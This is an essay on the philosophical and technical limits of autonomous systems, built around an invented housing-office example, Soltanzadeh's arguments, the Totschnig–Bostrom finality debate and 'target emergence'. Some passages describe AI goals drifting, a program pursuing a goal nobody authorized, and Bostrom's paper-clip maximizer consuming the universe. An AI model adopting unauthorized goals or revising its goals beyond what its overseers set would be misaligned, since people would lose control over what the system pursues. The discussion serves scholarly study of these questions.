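# Limits of autonomous systems: which tasks a machine can and cannot perform reliably

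## Tasks, activities and what a limit means

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions toward a given goal without step-by-step human direction. Examples include driverless cars, some weapons, and software agents that change code or run a database for their users. Philosophers have long asked whether there are human tasks that machines cannot perform reliably, and whether better technology would change that. These questions have become practical as autonomous systems take over more work.

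Philosophers, logicians and engineers disagree about which tasks machines can perform reliably. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, reviewed the main objections to machine intelligence and argued that many of them assumed human superiority. By contrast, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches human general intelligence, is impossible and not merely far off. Both positions concern machines in general. Whether a machine can do a particular job depends on the job and on what "cannot" means, and people who argue about limits often define both differently.

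### Automated and autonomous

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines an automated system as one that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An airbag, for example, has one trigger and one response. An autonomous system, according to *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian digital research institute bidt, takes on tasks so complex that its developers cannot specify beforehand what it should do in each situation, so they cannot always predict what it will do. A delivery robot, for example, has to find its way around a fallen tree that its developers did not account for in the code.

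Engineers disagree about the rest of the definition. ISO/IEC calls a system autonomous if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without outside control. The US standards agency NIST, in its framework for unmanned vehicles, refers instead to goals that human operators or other systems assign, and the German academy acatech refers to a predetermined goal. bidt points out that these definitions contradict each other. A car that drives itself to whatever address the passenger types in is autonomous under NIST's definition but only automated under ISO/IEC's. Engineers more commonly use the term in a sense close to NIST's, to mean that a machine acts without an operator toward a goal set from outside.

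In philosophy, autonomy means something different. It was originally the right of a state to make its own laws, and Immanuel Kant applied the idea to persons, who are autonomous when they are subject to a law they give themselves. Gransche explains in *Normgiving Technology?* that people need not invent this law. They find most of their rules in society, but they must be able to acknowledge a rule as binding on themselves or refuse it. A car with this kind of autonomy could refuse to drive to Munich, and would then be of little use as a car.

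Gransche distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Normative autonomy is the freedom to choose or reject purposes. Strategic autonomy is the choice of a way to reach a given purpose, such as a route. Operational autonomy is the choice of means along the way, such as how hard to brake. People can hand strategic and operational choices to a machine but, in Gransche's view, not the choice of purposes.

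Some of this is true by definition, since Gransche counts a machine as governed from outside simply because somebody built it. Wheeler's *Autonomy* starts from control instead, and draws on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who treats autonomy as a matter of degree. For Boden, an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped its behaviour, the more its inner mechanisms have arisen from its own workings rather than an outside design, and the more it can examine and change those mechanisms. Machines can meet all three criteria to some degree, but Wheeler thinks that even meeting them to a high degree falls short of full autonomy, which would also require an agent to form and revise a plan for its own life.

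Gransche replies that a learning machine changes its criteria only under rules of learning that somebody else laid down. One could say much the same of a child, who did not choose how to learn. Gransche then relies on the claim that people, however conditioned, can still make an exception of themselves, which no present machine can do, and sets aside the question of future machines as speculative. Bryson says more bluntly, in the conference slides *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, that the robot that determines its own behaviour is probably a "total anthropomorphic myth".

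We can find out whether a machine can check a payslip without settling this dispute. Wheeler separates the strong sense of autonomy, in which a system generates its own goals, from a milder one, in which people cede control of some domain to a system. The milder sense is enough for asking which tasks a machine can perform. It also leaves open who supplies the goal, so the label "autonomous" on a product is not evidence that the machine sets its own goals.

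### The housing office

*Strictly Human* (Soltanzadeh, 2022) describes a human activity by its overall goals, its governing norms and the intermediate steps people take to reach the goals and follow the norms. In an invented example, a city office allocates public housing. The overall goal is to house people in need, and the governing norms are the law, fairness and privacy. The intermediate steps are checking documents, ranking applicants, matching them to vacant flats and writing letters.

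Each step is a task in the ISO/IEC sense, an action required to achieve a specific goal, and the standard lists ranking among its examples. In this narrow sense, a program can rank 3,000 applicants by points score in a fraction of a second. Whether the points should go to years on the waiting list or to a damp bedroom is a question about the activity, and sorting faster doesn't answer it. Someone who says that a machine "can allocate housing", or that it never could, may mean the sorting or the whole activity. Which steps the office should hand over depends on what kind of limit, if any, applies to each.

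### Four claims that sound alike

"A machine cannot do this" can stand for any of four claims.

- The machine cannot do the task. A program that sees only the application forms cannot discover income that an applicant left off the form.
- The machine cannot do the task reliably. A program reads most old tenancy records correctly, but it sometimes reads the same page differently on a second run.
- Nobody can know that the machine does the task reliably. A program has made no serious mistake in its first thousand cases, which fits a rate of one in ten thousand and also a rate of one in five hundred.
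- The machine should not do the task. A program predicts accurately which tenants will fall behind with the rent, and the city still decides that no program may order an eviction.

A system can be able to perform a task without performing it reliably. Reliability, in the plain sense, is the probability that a system performs a task correctly under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, and one of its measures is whether an AI agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. The agent runs each task several times, and the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall measure is the average score across all tasks.

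Suppose two programs each handle half of the housing office's documents correctly. The first is always right about printed documents and always wrong about handwritten ones, which make up the other half. The second has an even chance of being right on every page. Their accuracy is identical, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. The office can use the first program by sending handwritten pages to a clerk, because the program is 100 percent reliable under the stated condition "printed documents only". No such condition would make the second program reliable. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without information about where the errors fall, and a fairly weak system can be dependable within a narrow range while a stronger one is not.

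Meeting a reliability target is different from knowing that it has been met. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator works with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to log a billion hours. It may well meet the target, but nobody could establish this by flying it and counting errors.

The claim that a machine should not do a task can hold however well the machine does it. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, perhaps even correct ones. *The Limits of Computation* quotes a 1976 passage in which he added that "they ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their answers on a basis no human being should accept. Building a better computer would not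 answer this objection, since Weizenbaum was not predicting that the computer would fail. People have often cited moral objections to automation as if they were predictions about performance.

### Kinds of limit

A practical limit comes from present methods, data or cost, and progress may remove it. The program that misreads old tenancy records has, as far as anyone can tell, a limit of this kind. A principled limit would remain however capable the machine became. Showing that a limit is principled takes an argument, because even a long list of failures is equally consistent with a practical limit. But a single success at the task refutes the claim that no machine can do it.

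*Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that engineers cannot produce general intelligence because they would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The standard objection is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. The essay rejects this objection as establishing nothing, and treats rising benchmark scores as weak evidence because recent audits have found fault with the methods behind them. Even if the objection holds, it shows only that general intelligence is possible in principle, and engineers would still have to find the program. But even if a generally intelligent machine is impossible, nearly everything the housing office wants to know remains open, because sorting applicants by points does not take general intelligence and writing a clear letter may not either.

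Principled limits can be logical or epistemic. A limit is logical if doing what people ask of the machine would lead to a contradiction. Suppose the city's rules give the next flat to the applicant who has waited longest, and also to the applicant in greatest need. If these are two different people and only one flat is vacant, no allocation obeys both rules. A limit is epistemic if the knowledge the task requires is unavailable. Suppose the form asks only for total household income, and an applicant enters 2,000 euros. The household may have two earners with 1,000 each, or one with 1,500 and one with 500. The form is the same in both cases, so the machine cannot determine how the income is split, even with more forms of the same design.

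*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys impossibility theorems and sorts them by mechanism. The clash between the city's two rules is what the paper calls a trade-off. The income form is an example of indistinguishability, in which a process turns different states of the world into the same data, so information is lost. The other categories are deduction, induction and intractability. Deduction includes Kurt Gödel's theorems on what formal systems can prove and Alan Turing's on what algorithms can decide. Induction concerns drawing general conclusions from finite experience. Intractability covers problems that have a solution, but finding it would take more time or memory than anyone has.

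They write that impossibility theorems "boil down to some contradiction". Epistemic limits also rest on logic, since nobody can recover the two incomes from their sum, but more information can remove them. The city can redesign the form to ask for each income separately. No information about the two applicants would make the city's two rules compatible, so it has to change a rule. An epistemic limit is therefore principled only relative to a fixed supply of information, and anyone who asserts one should say what information the machine may use.

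The theorems also tend to prove less than people infer from them. The "no free lunch" theorems establish that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every conceivable problem is equally likely. Housing applications have regularities that a program can learn, so that assumption does not hold for them. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the theorems about deduction rule out a 100 percent guarantee of security. An office that could accept one faulty letter in ten thousand does not need that guarantee, so these theorems do not rule out what it needs. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some results in their survey are too narrow or rest on hidden assumptions, and they mark several as unproven.

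Claims that a problem is intractable need particular care, because the difficulty may lie in the method used and not in the problem. The number of ways to assign 200 applicants to 200 flats has 375 digits, so no computer will ever try them all. Yet if each pairing has a score and the goal is the highest total, standard algorithms quickly find the best assignment without trying every one.

### Machines only, or people as well?

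Anyone who argues for a limit on machines has to consider whether people share it. If people do, the limit is no reason to prefer a clerk to a program.

The best-known case comes from logic. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of such statements and therefore have mathematical insights that no machine can have. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) summarises the core reply, which goes back to Turing, that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. This uncertainty matters because the Gödel statement for a system is sure to be true only if the system is consistent. To outdo a machine that reasons just as people do, a person would first have to know that human reasoning is consistent, which nobody knows.

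*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies an incompleteness result to language models and accepts that people have the same limit, provided their mathematical reasoning can be modelled as a finite formal system. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that intelligent behaviour is computable, and on that assumption a theorem about everything computable also applies to people. Someone who agrees with *Why machines will still not rule the world* that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems behind general intelligence can exempt people from the theorem, but must first show that this is true of brains.

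The test is fair only if the clerk and the program work under the same conditions. A clerk can telephone an applicant about a doubtful payslip, but a program that sees only the form cannot. This difference in what they can find out comes from access to information, and the city could remove it by letting the program make enquiries or forbidding the clerk to. Even when both share a limit in principle, either may make far more errors in practice, so the office has to compare their error rates.

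Moral objections to machine decisions can also be tested by asking whether they apply to people. Weizenbaum objected to the basis on which a computer decides, but the same objection would apply to a clerk who allocated flats on a private hunch. If the two cases differ, they differ in what happens after the decision. An applicant can demand reasons from the clerk and hold them to account, whereas Weizenbaum feared that nobody would be responsible any longer for the machine's output. A city could address that fear by naming an official who must defend each of the program's decisions, provided the official can find out enough about them to do so.

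## Who sets the goals and norms of an activity

People can hand many steps of an activity to a machine, but it is less clear that they can hand over the activity's goals and norms. The philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh argues in *Strictly Human* that some tasks in human activities are beyond autonomous systems, and that finding out which ones requires studying the activity before the machine. A common version of this view is that humans set the goals and machines only pursue them. This is roughly true of today's machines, but it is harder to show that it must be true, at least without defining "goal" so that only humans can set one.

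### The activity before the machine

Soltanzadeh calls this approach activity realism. It holds that what an object is depends on what somebody is doing with it. Philosophers of technology often identify an object by properties that do not depend on context, a habit Soltanzadeh criticises in *Problem-Solving Technologies* (2021) as irrelevant to practice. People use a knife to tighten a screw, for example, or rest a hammer on a bicycle patch until the glue dries. In a 2022 interview with the Asser Institute, which researches international law, Soltanzadeh recalled a hammer that hung as decoration in a shared house in Canberra, beside a note saying that it was not a hammer. The tenants still used it to smash up an old washing machine.

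A program that finds the fastest route serves an ambulance well but a sightseeing bus badly. Whether it does its job depends on the purpose of the trip, so nobody can tell from the program alone.

In the interview, Soltanzadeh distinguishes engaging in an activity from performing an action. People engage in activities, and technologies perform tasks for them. Engineers should therefore try to improve the whole activity, which a faster or more accurate machine may not do. Soltanzadeh adds that there are legal and moral reasons to keep something from technologies, but that we may also do so "because they are unable to do it in the first place".

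Activity realism alone does not justify a restriction to humans. According to *PEPTalk #16* (2023), the University of Amsterdam's announcement of a talk by Soltanzadeh, the useful categories are temporary and depend on an entity's role in the "activities of reflective beings". Humans are the obvious example, but the phrase does not exclude others. If a machine could reflect on what it was doing and why, an activity realist would presumably have to study its activities too.

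### The two conditions

*Strictly Human* argues for two kinds of limits, logical and epistemic. The premises below are reconstructed from the paper's abstract and the interview, and are not in Soltanzadeh's own words.

The logical argument runs as follows.

1. A step is a task that someone or something does in order to reach a goal or follow a norm.
2. Nothing therefore counts as a step, or as a step done correctly, until a goal or norm is in place.
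3. An autonomous system only performs steps.
4. So an autonomous system cannot set the goals and norms that its steps presuppose.

The epistemic argument needs no claim about who sets the goal.

1. A system performs a step reliably only if it can tell which action serves the goal and respects the norms in the case at hand.
2. For some steps, the information that would settle this is not available to the system.
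3. So the system cannot perform those steps reliably.

The first two premises of the logical argument are true by definition, so whether it shows anything about machines depends on the third. If the third premise is also a definition, the conclusion is only about the word "system", not about what a machine could do. NIST's definition of autonomy already includes goals set from outside, and the review *Integrations between Autonomous Systems and Modern Computing Techniques* defines a system as autonomous "with respect to a set of goals". If the third premise is a factual claim, it needs evidence about machines.

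The logical argument also doesn't show that the first goals must come from a person. A planning program can give goals to other programs, whose steps then presuppose goals that a machine set. This chain has to begin somewhere, but the argument shows only that it cannot begin with a step.

Soltanzadeh's military example belongs with the epistemic argument. An AI weapon does not make the mistakes that soldiers make out of fear, anger or lack of concentration, but Soltanzadeh expects it to be unreliable at telling combatants from civilians. One possible reason is that the difference depends on what a person is doing and why. A man with a rifle on a hillside may be guarding sheep, but a camera records only the man and the rifle. A soldier at the same distance sees no more than that. If the soldier does better, it may be because he can shout a warning and see how the man responds, or because he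 has spent a month in the valley and knows the shepherds. A machine might also obtain this extra information, as with the income form in the housing office.

Soltanzadeh concludes that an autonomous vehicle always needs a manual control option, and extends the reasoning to many other systems, including weapons. But the point about goals supports only a weaker conclusion. A passenger chooses the destination and may change it halfway, so the car needs a way to accept a new address or an order to stop, and a touchscreen is enough for that. A steering wheel instead lets someone take over a step that the car performs badly, such as following a police officer's hand signals at a broken traffic light. Whether a car should have one depends on how well it drives and whether the person in the seat would drive better, which is doubtful if that person has not driven for years.

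### Does a goal need a human to set it?

Biology makes it hard to believe that only people can give anything a goal, which is one way to defend the third premise. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain goals by the way a living thing maintains itself. They describe goals as "transient attractors in a dynamic sensorimotor field", roughly meaning that an organism's perceiving and moving settle toward a certain state for a while. These goals are related as means and ends, and all of them connect to maintaining the organism's own organisation. A fox looking for food has a goal in this sense, although nobody gave it one.

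*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies similar ideas to machines. In the enactive view of the mind, an organism has its own sense of success and failure because it sustains itself, and the world matters to it in light of its needs. The paper contrasts this with the methods engineers use. A control system continually compares its state with a target, as a thermostat compares the temperature of a room with its setting. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, rates its behaviour by what it led to over time. Both methods evaluate behaviour, but an engineer or a user chose the target or the reward.

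That is a fact about how people build machines, so it supports only a practical limit. It does not rule out a machine with standards of its own, but such a machine might not be useful to the housing office. If it maintained itself as an organism does, one of its goals would be to keep running, whereas the office's goal is to give flats to people who need them. Having goals, as the fox does, is different from setting the goals of an activity shared with other people.

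One argument in the debate on responsibility is that, although AI systems can identify and pursue goals, nobody can make sense of what a system does without asking what it is for, and the answer leads back to goals and values that people built into it. For example, a program that monitors psychiatric patients might overestimate the risk of a crisis in uncertain cases. The code shows how the program arrives at a warning, but explaining why it errs toward false alarms requires knowing that the designers wanted to encourage patients to seek help. On this view, the people who designed and deployed the program have to answer for the false alarms, and the program itself is not morally responsible.

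The argument works well for a program like this one, whose purpose comes from its designers. It is weaker for a system that acquires a goal its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Someone still decided to release that system and may be to blame for that, but the designers' purposes would no longer explain its behaviour.

### Could a machine revise its final goal?

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a machine that chooses its own ends cannot be ruled out. An agent would have this "full autonomy" if it decided unprompted to devote itself to knowledge or to justice. Totschnig does not claim that anyone can build such a machine today.

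Totschnig's opponents include Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both well known for writing about the dangers of advanced AI. They distinguish an agent's final goal from its instrumental goals, which *Instrumental succession* defines as intermediate milestones on the way to the final one. They argue that a rational agent will never choose to give up its final goal, because it judges every action by its current final goal, and giving that goal up would make the agent less likely to achieve it. Totschnig calls this the finality argument.

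Suppose an agent's final goal is to make paper clips, and it can rewrite itself to make staples instead. It expects to make a million paper clips if it stays as it is, and a million staples but no paper clips if it rewrites itself. When it chooses, it still judges both options only by the number of paper clips, so it leaves itself alone. The staples could count in favour of switching only if they served some higher goal, and by definition no goal ranks above the final one.

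If the finality argument is sound, people who build a machine with a final goal fix that goal permanently. Bostrom's example shows why this is alarming. A superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips converts the whole universe into them, because its goal includes no point at which to stop. By the same reasoning, there is some hope, since a machine built to serve humanity would go on doing so.

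Totschnig considers two quick objections to the finality argument and finds neither conclusive. The first is that people do change their ultimate goals, for example when a political activist decides to live for her family instead. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with a jumble of competing impulses, so the activist never had a truly final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine one. The second objection is that noticing that a goal has become absurd seems to be a mark of intelligence. Defenders reply that this projects human habits onto machines, and that another kind of mind might see what people call obstinacy as consistency.

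The objection Totschnig considers decisive is that the finality argument wrongly assumes an agent's beliefs about the world are separate from its ultimate aims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes this assumption explicit by holding that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon identify the thesis as a premise in the case that AI threatens human existence. Present machines seem to support it, since engineers could program a self-driving car to knock over stop signs and it would use the same knowledge of the streets. But Totschnig points out that an agent can only understand its goal in terms of what it knows about the world, so a learning agent may understand its goal differently as its understanding of the world changes.

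The paper clip machine would run into this problem. Once it has used up all the paper and everyone who might want to clip it, it must decide whether a bent wire that can never hold paper together is still a paper clip. Its makers probably never thought about this. If it concludes that a paper clip has to be usable, it will stop well before the end of the universe. Totschnig argues that whether an agent regards a goal as valid at all also depends on how it understands the world.

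The point about meaning is convincing, but it does not establish full autonomy. A machine that works out what a paper clip is interprets a goal that somebody else set, much as a judge interprets somebody else's rule when deciding whether a bicycle is a "vehicle" under a park's bylaws. Still, a long series of interpretations can change a rule until its makers would not recognise it, and those who wrote "make paper clips" can hardly claim to have chosen the result. To show that a machine could reject a goal as well as interpret it, Totschnig needs the further claim about validity, which involves values.

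In the commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) describes values in Totschnig's account as higher-order norms that give goals their force. An agent could then drop a goal because it conflicts with a value. Totschnig considers several ways a highly intelligent machine might come to have values, and in all of them it learns, evolves or deduces something for itself. If so, people cannot be sure which values the machine will end up with. Dennis asks why people could not build the values in from the start.

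Dennis agrees that a superintelligence with a rigid notion of paper clips is hard to imagine, but doubts that this proves anything about what can exist. Dennis also rejects the finality argument because it assumes that the agent can predict perfectly what its actions will do, and a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent that wants to keep its goal may therefore change it by accident. A machine short of time may also settle for a good enough action, and one that accounts for risk may pass up the action with the highest expected score. Dennis thinks such machines might sometimes even change their goals deliberately.

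A machine's goal could change by mistake, so the claim that it can never change is false. This possibility is weaker support for full autonomy, because an agent that loses its goal by accident has not chosen a new one, just as a person whose character changes after a head injury has not chosen the change. Only deliberate changes would support the case for full autonomy, and Dennis offers a plausible mechanism for them but no example.

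Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires a change of final goal. An agent whose fixed goal is to serve humanity might make paper clips until it judges that there are enough, then turn to something else that people need. Totschnig would probably still call it only weakly autonomous, since its highest goal never changes. Dennis replies that many people would call it fully autonomous, and that philosophers have not settled what "autonomous" means. The disagreement seems to be largely about the word, since nobody disputes what the agent does. Its final goal is so vague that it would have to make many decisions about what serving humanity involves.

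Part of the dispute also depends on treating a goal as a quantity to maximise. Dennis notes that in AI planning, an older branch of the field, a goal is usually a state of the world that is either reached or not, so the equivalent goal would be "enough paper clips". An agent of this kind need not have a final goal. In 2020, however, there was no widely accepted method for letting such an agent add new goals. Existing systems mostly used values to restrict how they pursued goals, not to generate goals. For example, an "ethical governor" checks an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions against the laws of war and can veto them.

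Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher who discussed Totschnig's article on a research ethics blog, raises a different worry. Participants in the debate seem to assume that people should project an image of themselves onto future AI, and that the only mistake is to model it on today's machines instead of human intelligence. Segerdahl asks whether this projection is a sensible aim. The worry is fair, and it applies to both sides. Bostrom's agent, with its single well-defined goal, resembles the agent in an economics textbook, while Totschnig's resembles a thoughtful middle-aged person. Real systems may resemble neither. The claim that only humans can set goals is at best unproven, since the finality argument fails at least for agents with imperfect knowledge and no other argument discussed here shows that goals must come from people.

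### Where a step ends and a goal begins

Existing machines set goals all the time if sub-goals count. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a self-driving car's mission as taking someone from a starting point to a destination, which entails a series of short- and medium-term goals. It separates transient goals, such as arriving at the station, which the car can set aside once it reaches them, from invariant goals, such as not hitting anyone, which it must satisfy continuously. Soltanzadeh's scheme would probably class the rule against hitting people as a governing norm, so an engineer and a philosopher can agree about everything the car does and still disagree about how many of its goals came from people.

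*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes a design for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act over many steps. People specify the norms, but the system does much of the goal-setting, updating its goals as it works. It checks each new goal against the norms before adopting it, and it checks each plan before acting. It also logs its goals so that researchers can measure how coherently it pursued them.

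Someone who holds that humans set the goals can reply that these are only sub-goals. This reply works as long as the overall goal is definite. If the goal is to be at the station by nine, taking the ring road is plainly a step toward it. The city's goal of housing people in need is much less definite, so it is harder to tell whether something is a step toward the goal or a goal itself.

Suppose the housing office lets a program choose its own sub-goals for keeping the waiting list in order. The program sends reminders to applicants whose documents are incomplete, and it removes anyone who has not answered a letter for six months, on the assumption that they have found somewhere to live. But some of the people who do not answer letters have no fixed address, and they may need a flat more than anyone else on the list. The reminders help the office reach its goal, whereas the six-month rule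 partly defines that goal, because it determines who counts as in need.

A rough test is whether the goal, as people have already stated it, is enough to judge how well a sub-goal works. The office can count how many applicants complete their documents after a reminder. But counting cannot settle whether a homeless applicant who missed two letters should keep their place, unless the office has already decided what it owes to people who are hard to reach. When the stated goal is not enough to judge a sub-goal, whoever picks the sub-goal is helping to set the goal. Reasonable people will disagree about particular cases, but a task is not necessarily safe to hand over just because it is labelled an "intermediate step".

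Machines can propose norms, too. Suppose a housing office must choose between two applicants for the same flat. One has waited eight years in a dry room, and the other has waited two years and sleeps in a damp one. The office gives one point per year of waiting but has yet to decide how many points a damp bedroom is worth. The second applicant overtakes the first only if it is worth more than six. A program can calculate this threshold for every pair of applicants on the list, then draft three versions of the rule and estimate who would gain and who would lose under each. This is useful work that would take a clerk weeks.

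The calculation does not determine how many points a damp bedroom should be worth. A program could estimate the weight that clerks implicitly gave to damp in their past decisions, say 4.5 points, but that estimate only describes past practice. A clerk could not find the right number in the same records either. In practice, the city council sets the number by vote. The vote makes the number the rule but does not show that it is correct, and the councillors who lost may still think it is wrong.

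### Producing a goal and authorizing it

This suggests a distinction between producing a goal and authorizing it, which the dispute about goals tends to blur. Producing a goal means causing somebody or something to pursue it, which takes only influence and sometimes happens without intention. Authorizing a goal means establishing it as the goal of the activity, so that participants can be held to it. This requires a role that other people recognise.

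Suppose the company selling the housing program has set it by default to minimize the time flats stand empty, and the clerks follow the program's list. After a year, single applicants with tidy paperwork are getting flats ahead of large families whose papers take longer. The office is in effect pursuing quick turnover, a goal that came from the program and that nobody authorized. A councillor who discovered this would object that the council never decided on that goal, and it would hardly reassure her to learn that the program is very intelligent.

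A goal can also be authorized without being good. The council might copy a poor points rule from a neighbouring city while a retired statistician in the public gallery has a much better one. Her rule has no force until the council adopts it, because capability does not give people authority either.

The distinction also suggests a better reading of Soltanzadeh's claim that some things are beyond technologies for reasons other than law and morality. Nobody can resign from someone else's job, because a letter from the wrong person doesn't count as a resignation, even if it is well written and no rule forbids sending it. If setting the goals of public housing is like this, a machine that lacks the role cannot do it, however good its proposals are. Soltanzadeh may have meant something else, but on this reading the conclusion no longer depends on machines being unable to form goals.

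*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* argues that autonomy requires at least two beings who recognise each other as autonomous, and is not a property or list of properties that one could look for inside a person or a machine. No one can tell from a person's words or actions alone whether they act for moral reasons, so treating them as someone who does is an act of acknowledgement. The paper concludes that this limits the responsibilities people can delegate to machines. If this is right, passing more tests would not give a machine the authority to set goals.

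But people can extend recognition to machines. The law lets companies own property and sign contracts, though a company has no mind of its own and acts through its staff. A society could in principle give some machines a comparable status, or even a vote. The limit on authority is unusual because it counts as principled, yet a legislature could remove it without any progress in technology. Those who think it should stay need political and moral arguments, because the question can't be settled by evidence about what machines can do.

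The council can also give a program's rules authority without giving machines any special status. Suppose it decides that rents will follow the consumer price index. Each year a formula produces a figure that no councillor chose, and tenants still owe it. The figure has the council's authority because the council adopted the formula and can repeal it. The council could adopt a program's points rule in the same way, including a rule that the program adjusts every year. This becomes harder to defend as the mandate gets vaguer. An instruction to "follow the index" leaves nearly nothing to decide, but if the council tells a program to "decide what public housing is for", it keeps only the power to take that decision back.

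*What machines shouldn't do* argues for a much tighter limit. It holds that people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines at all, and that they have to decide which outputs are appropriate before they ask how to keep a system under meaningful human control. This would presumably rule out a program that rates how badly an applicant needs a flat, even if the council had approved the rating scale. The argument is about what people should do, and it seems too strict for a scale that only adds up points the council has fixed. It is more persuasive where a program evaluates by criteria that nobody has stated, because the council then has no rule to approve or reject.

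Approval also means little if the council could not realistically have refused. Councillors who receive a single 200-page proposal the evening before the vote are likely to pass it, whether a program or a firm of consultants wrote it. They can also authorize a choice only if it reaches them. The six-month rule would probably never come before the council, because the office would see it as a way to keep the list tidy.

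## Goals that take shape during the work

A council can approve a rule without knowing exactly what it wants the rule to achieve. Councillors who voted to favour applicants in damp flats may look at the first list a program produces from the rule and realize that their real concern was children sleeping in damp rooms, which the rule leaves out. They had not given the program this aim because they had not put it into words, and perhaps had not formed it, until they saw the list.

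In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) use cases like this to argue that some tasks will need people however capable AI becomes, because those tasks have no complete standard of success until people engage with drafts. They call the forming or changing of the standard through the work "target emergence".

### Three grounds for human participation

Fourati and colleagues distinguish three reasons for keeping people involved. The technical reason is that people can do things the machine can't, such as correcting its mistakes or tasting the recipes it has found chemically promising. This reason weakens as AI improves, because a machine may acquire the missing ability or get the same result in another way. It lasts only if some technical limitations or useful differences between people and machines remain.

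The normative reason to keep people involved is that taking part matters in itself. A physician reviews an AI system's recommendation because she remains responsible for the treatment, and a student works through a proof to get better at proving things. Even as AI improves, these reasons hold for as long as people care about responsibility and learning.

The emergence ground is meant to hold even if machines can do everything people can and nobody values taking part. If the standard of success forms only as a person responds to drafts, the task still needs that person. This is the only one of the three grounds that would set a principled limit on what machines can do alone, though it does not cover every task. Fourati and colleagues accept that machines can convert units, transcribe speech and sort records largely by themselves, and that a designer who has settled her priorities can automate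 the routine work that follows.

### A target that changes with the drafts

They define a target as whatever at least partly determines what counts as success, relevance, improvement or failure at a given time. Let Gₜ be the target in round *t*, and let Hₜ be the history up to that round, including the earlier targets and drafts, what the person and the system did, and what the person thought of the results.

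Conventional optimization keeps the initial target, G₀, throughout. The system produces one draft after another and measures each against G₀, so the drafts improve but the standard stays the same. With target emergence, the next target depends on the history:

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Here Φ stands for whatever process turns the history into the next target. A fixed target is the special case in which Φ always returns G₀. Fourati and colleagues assume almost nothing else about Φ, not even that it is computable. The equation is therefore a compact way to write their claim, but it is not evidence that people's targets behave this way.

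The main example is a user who asks an AI system for an image of a modern coffee shop. If she asks for a brighter picture with less background blur, she changes only the draft. If she asks for several rough versions from different camera angles before the system refines one, she changes the procedure. But after seeing some images, she may realize that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead, which makes even an almost finished image of the modern shop useless to her.

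Drafts can affect a target in three ways, which Fourati and colleagues call revealing, refining and constituting it. Drafts reveal the user's target if she had a neighbourhood café in mind all along and "modern coffee shop" was a poor description of it. They refine it if she still wants a modern coffee shop but works out from the images what that means to her, perhaps daylight, pale wood and only a few tables. They constitute it if she did want a modern coffee shop but the images led her to judge by a different standard, such as warmth.

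An observer may be unable to tell whether a user already had a preference or formed it during the work. In both cases the user asks for a modern coffee shop, looks at some images and then asks for a café. The difference matters because a better system might have guessed a preference that already existed.

### Wicked problems and constructed preferences

The idea is much older than generative AI. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) distinguished the "wicked" problems of public policy from "tame" ones such as finding checkmate in five moves, where the player knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. They argued that, with a wicked problem, finding the problem is the same as finding the solution. Planners who want to reduce poverty, for example, first have to decide what the problem is, and someone who traces it to poor schooling has already started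 to choose a remedy.

Work on a wicked problem is also never complete. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience, or because they decide the plan is good enough. Rittel and Webber did not think optimization could get around this. Somebody has to construct the measure of performance and the constraints before a computer can search for the best plan, and Rittel and Webber considered this step the wicked part.

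Wicked problems differ from the coffee shop example because attempts at a solution are hard to undo. The user loses almost nothing by discarding twenty images, but a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. A points rule for housing is somewhere in between. A program can show the council the list that a draft rule would produce, but not how the families on it will be living in ten years. Drafts are most useful for forming a goal when they are easy to make and discard, and closely resemble the final result.

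Psychologists reached a related conclusion from experiments on individuals. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers compared two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Gamblers who didn't win would lose some chips. People chose the two bets about equally often. Yet 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price for the other one.

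So the bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the experimenters asked. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering rather than recall ones they already had. If so, there may be no complete G₀ for a machine to discover. But these reversals disappeared in some market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that practice can settle at least some preferences.

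### Better inference

Fourati and colleagues accept that a more capable system could infer what someone wants when that person has a stable goal and has only described it badly. When the goal is still forming, they argue, even an excellent reading of the person's present preferences leaves something out. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 interactive systems, similarly treats uncertainty about what users want as a lasting property of interaction rather than a temporary recognition error.

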